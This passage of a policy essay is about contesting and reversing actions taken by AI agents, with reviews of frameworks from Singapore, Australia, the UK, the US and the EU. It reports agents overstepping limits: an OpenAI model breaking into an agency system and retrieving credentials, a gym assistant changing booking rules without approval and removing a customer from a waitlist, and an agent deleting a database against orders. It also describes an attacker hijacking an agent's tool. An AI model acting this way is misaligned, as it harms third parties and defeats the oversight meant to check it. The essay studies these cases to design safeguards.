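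The first condition was not met for 84 days, because the agency didn't know it had anything to object to. For the first eight weeks, OpenAI apparently didn't know either. It found the breach only after a separate incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face, led it to review billions of earlier runs. It then took another 29 days to write to the agency. The choice of inbox added only about a day and a half. Services Australia then needed four days to confirm the fault, and more time passed before senior officials heard about it.

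The first email was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This matters for repair because an agency that knows someone has copied its passwords can change them. Until it does, anyone holding the copies may be able to use them.

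Only part of the breach was reversible. Staff could close the vulnerability, delete the files that the model had written and change the credentials, but they couldn't undo the transfer of data to OpenAI's systems. The stolen statistics were aggregates, so the lasting harm was probably small. If the data had been patients' records, the same commands would have caused a permanent loss of privacy, even though most of them only read files, which looks harmless in a list of tool calls.

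Delay can also destroy the evidence needed for a challenge. If an organisation deletes its detailed server logs after 60 days and hears of a breach on day 84, it has to rely on an account it can't check from the company it might want to hold responsible.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found the timeliness and method of disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, were not suited to an incident like this one. The review recommended considering compulsory reporting within a fixed time. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that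 the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations.

### A lost place on a gym waiting list

The agency and the two founders, as organisations or customers, at least had somebody to write to. A smaller Australian case more closely resembles that of the woman who lost her wedding booking. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval so that its user could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back.

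That customer may have known only that they never got a place. Even if they had been notified, the gym would have had to accept their complaint, find the earlier order of the list and act before the class. Staff could probably have done all of this in a few minutes, but after the class they could offer only a different one.

### Why incident counts aren't error rates

The gym case became public because a broadcaster, ABC News, reported it, and most people who lose a place on a waiting list don't attract reporters. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on at least four things:

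reports = *n* × *p* × *d* × *s*

Here *n* is the number of runs, *p* the share that cause an incident, *d* the share of incidents that someone notices and *s* the share of noticed incidents that become public. Suppose agents complete ten million runs in a year and one in a million causes an incident. If people notice half of the ten incidents and publish a fifth of those, the public hears of one. If the next year a new law makes every noticed incident public, the public hears of five, although the agents are as safe as before.

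Companies have had considerable control over whether the public learns of incidents involving their agents. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and that the company refused to tell two members of Congress whether it knew of others like the one at Hugging Face. In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or two days for the worst, but these reports aren't necessarily public. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but not when the report arrived.

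The number of incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. OpenAI's review found activity on four Australian government websites. On one, the model broke into a non-public system. On another, attempts to get around access controls failed, and the agents appear to have downloaded only public material. The review therefore found one incident if only break-ins count, but at least two if unauthorised attempts also count. For a third site, OpenAI couldn't say how much of the information should have been accessible.

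A company's own clean record is also less reassuring than it seems. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without an incident, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit for its true incident rate is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 runs a day would produce an average of about three incidents daily. Billions of runs could support a much stronger conclusion, but only if the company can recognise an incident in its logs. OpenAI's logs held evidence of the Medicare breach for almost eight weeks before its security team documented it.

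## Proposals for making agents' actions contestable and reversible

PocketOS lost its database because the agent didn't need approval, the deletion took effect immediately, and the same call destroyed the backups. Researchers and governments have proposed remedies for each of these weaknesses. They include requiring an agent to get approval before doing anything irreversible and delaying when its actions take effect. Shared systems could also make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent and to reverse what it did. Most of these proposals help the organisation using the agent more than they help outsiders.

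### Letting agents act alone only on what people can undo

Singapore published the first government framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The current version is the Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA's) *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It advises organisations to consider how easily they could reverse an agent's changes before deciding whether to use an agent. An agent can move a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but a contract or sale creates obligations to somebody else. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages, and before high-stakes or unusual ones. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

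Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, applied this approach to its own IT support. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks |
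| 30% | Corrections to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live software | People only |

Dayos treats every action in the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for requests for access. If the agent wrongly lets an employee into the salary files, the company can withdraw her access in seconds, but she will still know what she read. The fortnightly check might not catch the mistake until 13 days later. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no figures for mistakes or reversals. The case therefore shows that a company can run such a system, but doesn't show whether the system is safe.

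IMDA also advises enforcing approval through software instead of instructions to the agent, because an agent may forget instructions or an attacker may bypass them. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database after its user had told it not to change anything without permission. An approval can also be too broad. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, lets a developer permanently approve a type of command for a project. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer again.

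### Delays, escrow and spending caps

A delay gives people time to object after someone has ordered an action but before it takes effect. Unlike approval, it can help people who aren't the agent's users, if they hear about the action in time.

The right length for the delay depends on how quickly people notice mistakes and what waiting costs. Suppose one cancelled order in 200 is a mistake that costs €900 if nobody catches it. A four-hour delay that catches 60 per cent of the mistakes saves an average of €2.70 per cancellation, and a 24-hour delay that catches 90 per cent saves €4.05. The extra 20 hours save only €1.35 more per cancellation, so a seller who would lose more than that by keeping the goods off the market for those hours should choose the shorter delay.

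Escrow makes it easier to return money, because a neutral party holds the payment until both sides have met agreed conditions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the devices that could help agents make reliable agreements. The paper also suggests that two users could agree to reverse a deal if an independent party finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards. If the money is still in escrow, the buyer gets it back without pursuing the seller. But a seller who has already shipped the goods has to wait for payment and, if the deal is reversed, may have to recover the goods.

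A spending cap limits the damage an agent can do, but it creates a pause only when the agent reaches it. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above that. If the payroll is €200,000 and the cap is €210,000, the hardware would stop an error that turned a €3,000 salary into €30,000, but not one that turned it into €6,000. The company would then have to recover €3,000 from the employee, which is usually possible.

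### Agent identifiers and shared rollback

Chan and colleagues argue that training agents to behave well isn't enough, just as road safety depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons. They propose shared systems outside the agents, including these:

- **Identity binding** links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them.
- **An agent ID** identifies one running copy of an agent, and can connect any sub-agents it creates to the original.
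- **Rollback infrastructure** provides a way to cancel or undo an agent's actions, and a way for people to request this.

Suppose the village hall from the earlier example had required an ID before letting an agent edit its calendar. The birthday party entry would have carried the ID of the man's agent, and the hall could have sent the woman's complaint to an intermediary that had his name on file. The intermediary could then have forwarded the complaint to him or, under agreed conditions, revealed who he was. Keeping names with an intermediary matters because, as Chan and colleagues warn, reducing anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. AI Frontiers suggests requiring more identification for more consequential actions, just as people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

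IDs could also help services warn one another. A website can stop a malfunctioning agent by cancelling its access key, but *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that the agent can still go to other websites. If those websites recognised its ID, they could refuse it too.

This works only if many services use the same IDs, whereas a company can benefit from its own rollback system even if no other company has one. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan thinks private companies can build most of what is needed, and suggests that online platforms could block agents that don't identify themselves. But businesses have a reason to resist undoing transactions, since a shop can't predict demand if customers' agents keep reversing their orders. Chan and colleagues say governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh the burden on businesses, as the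 US did by law for fraudulent credit card payments.

An ID shows which agent acted but not who was controlling it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a purchasing agent with excessive permissions. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments in the agent's name. The logs look normal, which delays detection. To be useful in a dispute, a log has to record both where each instruction came from and which agent carried it out. IMDA recommends making records of failures impossible to delete. Someone other than the agent's owner must also be able to read them to check the owner's account.

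### Which official documents are binding

Singapore's framework is advisory, as is the joint guidance that the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), announced on 1 May. The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it also calls for human approval before actions such as deleting critical records, and for putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Taken literally, the joint guidance would rule out Terminal 3's payroll agent, which IMDA presents as an example of good controls. An organisation operating in both Singapore and the UK therefore can't treat the two documents as one standard.

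The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments by 2 April.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also published guidance, but much of it explains existing law. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026) says a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds in breach of consumer law, the business could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. This gives businesses a strong incentive to correct mistakes, but it protects consumers who deal with the business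 and not other people the agent might harm, for example by deleting their bookings.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government agencies to notify individuals, groups, communities and businesses when AI has materially influenced an action that significantly affects them, and to tell them how to challenge it. The advice also applies when an agency fails to act or when AI only made a recommendation. The Digital Transformation Agency has since added advice on agents to its technical standard for AI, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

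Inside Global Tech reports that the French and Spanish data protection authorities have published their views on agents. The binding rules in the EU are still the GDPR and, from December 2027, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

| Document | Legal force | What it asks for | Whom it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Advice | Approval before irreversible actions, agent IDs, permanent logs | Organisations using agents, and their users |
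| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Advice | Low-risk uses only, with limited permissions | Organisations using agents |
| Booth and colleagues | Draft proposal | A project on agents' identity and authority | Organisations using agents |
| CMA | Advice on binding law | Monitoring, quick repairs, respect for refund and cancellation rights | Consumers |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Advice, alongside binding administrative law | Notice and a chance to challenge | Anyone a government action significantly affects |

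### The American workshop and the policy it addressed

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations for government systems, following a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes one participant with severe disabilities who struggled to challenge an Idaho agency's decisions after the agency automated its assessment of her needs.

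Landau and colleagues want agencies to notify the public before adopting an automated system. Agencies should also tell each person how the system reached a decision about her and what she must show to contest it. If the law promises medically necessary care, for example, she should be able to present evidence of necessity that the software doesn't consider. Contractors shouldn't be able to block her challenge by claiming trade secrecy. Landau and colleagues also want agencies to plan an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system that proves too hard to contest, and to treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a fault.

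Another recommendation is that a system should be able to reproduce a disputed decision from the same inputs. This is harder for an agent than for a benefits calculator because an agent may have relied on a web page that has since changed. The agency would need to save the agent's inputs as well as the software version.

The organisers wanted the government to turn contestability into binding standards under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. This partly happened in March 2024, when the White House budget office issued a memo on federal uses of AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes the memo as requiring notice, human consideration and remedies for people harmed by certain uses. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memo that April. The new memo kept human review and a chance to appeal for high-impact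 uses, but dropped the separate duty to notify people harmed by a decision.

### An order cancelled by mistake

A hypothetical case shows how these proposals could work together. A building contractor orders 40 heaters from a wholesaler for €6,000, to install in a nursing home on Friday. On Monday the contractor asks its agent to cancel a duplicate order, number 118. At 9:00 the agent mistakenly cancels number 181, the real order. The firms have agreed that the wholesaler will hold the goods from any cancelled order for four hours. At 13:05 the wholesaler's own agent sells the heaters to a school for €6,200, and at 15:00 a contractor employee notices the mistake.

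At 9:00 the wholesaler's system had sent a named employee at each firm a notice with the order number, the agent's ID and the deadline for restoring the order. Sending it only to the contractor's agent would have been useless, because the agent would probably have confirmed its own mistake. Once the contractor sees that the delivery is at risk, it must tell the nursing home. Nobody needs to tell the school unless a proposed remedy would affect its purchase.

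The nursing home can object as well as the contractor, because the agreement gives that right to anyone named as the recipient of a delivery. Otherwise the contractor could save money by accepting a late delivery while the residents went cold. The school can object to any remedy that would take its heaters away.

The contractor could have restored the order itself until 13:00, but now a mediator whom neither firm controls has 24 hours to decide. Software can establish from the logs that the instruction was for 118 and the agent cancelled 181. The mediator is a person because the remedy also depends on facts that aren't in the logs, such as how badly the school and the nursing home need the heaters this week.

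The school can keep the heaters because it bought them after the hold had ended and had no reason to suspect a problem. The mediator asks whether the school could wait for the wholesaler's next delivery, and the school agrees to do so for €300. The nursing home gets the original heaters on Friday. If the school had refused, the contractor would have had to buy similar heaters elsewhere for €6,900 including express delivery, €900 more than it had planned.

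The contractor pays the €300, since its agent made the mistake and its employee missed the notice. It may be able to recover the money from its insurer or the company that supplied the agent. If the wholesaler's agent had sold the heaters at 11:00, during the hold, the wholesaler would have paid instead.

All this depends on an agreement made beforehand. Without one, contract law would probably treat the cancellation as the contractor's own act, because the wholesaler had no reason to suspect a mistake.

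### People who don't know that an agent acted

The nursing home heard about the problem because the contractor had to report it. Nobody had to notify the woman who lost her wedding booking or the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list. A rule requiring notice whenever an agent acts might not have helped them, because an agent that uses an ordinary website can look like a person.

The best solution is to notify people whenever they lose something, whatever the cause. The hall's calendar could email anyone whose booking disappears and let her restore it within 48 hours, whether an agent, a person or a software fault had deleted it. She would need the agent's ID only if she later wanted somebody to pay for the damage.

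This doesn't help people whose loss leaves no record, such as a traveller who would have bought a cheap ticket if someone's agent hadn't reserved them all. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report harmful actions they see other agents take. Such reports might reveal a pattern of bulk reservations, even if nobody could identify every traveller affected.

People other than an agent's users also need somewhere to complain. IMDA recommends giving users a human to contact when the agent malfunctions or they disagree with a decision. An organisation could publish the same contact at little extra cost, and accept complaints from anyone who can show that the agent changed something they relied on.

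### More actions and complaints than people can review

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously supervise everything agents do. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 500 hours. If 0.8 per cent were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, checking only those 80 would take four hours.

That saving depends on software recognising which actions are irreversible. When Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate based on reversibility, it didn't reduce the number of approval requests. People also miss errors in the requests they review. Letting agents do most of their work where mistakes can't spread is more reliable. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, reduced the burden on its developers by letting coding agents run some commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without constantly asking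 for approval. The developers can then give more attention to steps that affect something outside the sandbox.

Agents can also produce more complaints than people can handle. Landau and colleagues mention the risk that AI will flood government consultations with comments, and Chan and colleagues expect similar problems with false incident reports. A competitor might dispute every cancellation just to keep the wholesaler's stock frozen.

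Suppose pausing a transaction costs €20 and a genuine challenge prevents a loss of €900. Automatic pauses are worthwhile as long as at least one challenge in 45 is genuine. If 100 out of 1,000 challenges are genuine, the pauses cost €20,000 and save €90,000. If software then adds 10,000 false challenges, the pauses cost €220,000 and still save €90,000.

Requiring a verified identity and limiting how many pauses each person can request would stop most of this abuse. The system could also require more evidence for a reversal than for a short pause, following Huang and Grote's two standards of proof. Businesses that repeatedly make false challenges could have to pay for the delays they cause. Charging benefit claimants would be a mistake because it would deter the people with the least money even when they were right.

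Honest users can misuse reversals too, by supervising their agents less carefully because they think they can undo any mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest using insurance terms to discourage this, for example by making users pay part of the cost. The contractor's €300 has the same effect. The agent's user should pay the charge, not the person seeking a remedy for what the agent did to her.

### When a reversal harms someone else

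Suppose the school's agent had promised the school's old heaters to a charity, and the charity's agent had then cancelled its own order for heaters. If the school were forced to give up its new heaters, it would have to keep the old ones, and the charity would have none. Cancelling trades after the 2010 crash caused similar problems for traders who had already resold their shares.

A partial solution is to find out who has relied on a transaction before reversing it. The reversal should normally stop at the first person who relied on it in good faith, and anyone still left with a loss should receive compensation. This protects the school and the charity but may leave the original victim with only money, which is acceptable for heaters but much less acceptable for something irreplaceable.

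The good-faith rule shouldn't protect the person whose own agent caused the harm. The village hall should therefore give the woman her date back, and the man whose agent took it should pay any costs his guests can't recover.

Preventing the chain from forming would be better. The wholesaler could have sold the heaters to the school at 10:00 on the condition that the contractor had until 13:00 to reclaim them. The school's agent would then have known not to promise the old heaters to anyone before 13:00. Every agent in the chain would have to pass on the same deadline, because if five firms each added a new four-hour hold, the last buyer could wait 20 hours.

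### Using AI to review appeals

An AI reviewer could compare an agent's instructions with its actions in seconds, which may be the only way to fit a review into a 30-minute undo window. It could also read every complaint and identify when hundreds concern the same fault. Under Robodebt, nobody was responsible for systematically reviewing the tribunal's decisions for shared faults.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted automated system could supervise an agent in place of the user, especially when there are too many warnings for a person to handle. Deciding an appeal is more serious than raising a warning, because rejecting an appeal may end someone's chance of a remedy.

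One compromise is to let AI grant appeals but leave any refusal to a person. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing a benefit, and AI grants 600 clear cases. If staff need half an hour for each appeal, the remaining 400 take them 200 hours, instead of 500 hours for all 1,000. The agency would still have to check a sample of the AI's approvals for mistakes and fraud.

This compromise doesn't work in a dispute between two outsiders, because granting the contractor's claim could mean taking the school's heaters. In such cases, an AI could order a short pause that someone can lift, and leave the final remedy to a person.

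Even a very capable reviewer needs to be independent. If an agent misreads a contract in 50 cases and a reviewer built on the same model repeats the misreading in 35 of them, the reviewer can correct at most 15. The company that made the original decision also shouldn't be free to replace a reviewer for ruling against it too often.

A person with real authority should make the ruling when it would be hard to reverse, when it could harm someone outside the dispute, or when the appeal depends on evidence that the automated process leaves out. Sometimes the law already requires human involvement, as the Digital Services Act does for complaints to platforms.

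An independent body must hear challenges to a rule itself or to the organisation's right to make it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that an online platform's court-like review can improve how the platform applies its rules but can't justify its power to make them. The same is true of an AI reviewer that the platform controls. The independent body could use AI to sort evidence and draft rulings, as long as it chose the system and a named person was responsible for the result. It would also need the power to change the rule for everyone. AI might have found the averaging error in the first hundred Robodebt appeals, but officials ignored the tribunal and could have ignored the AI's findings as well.
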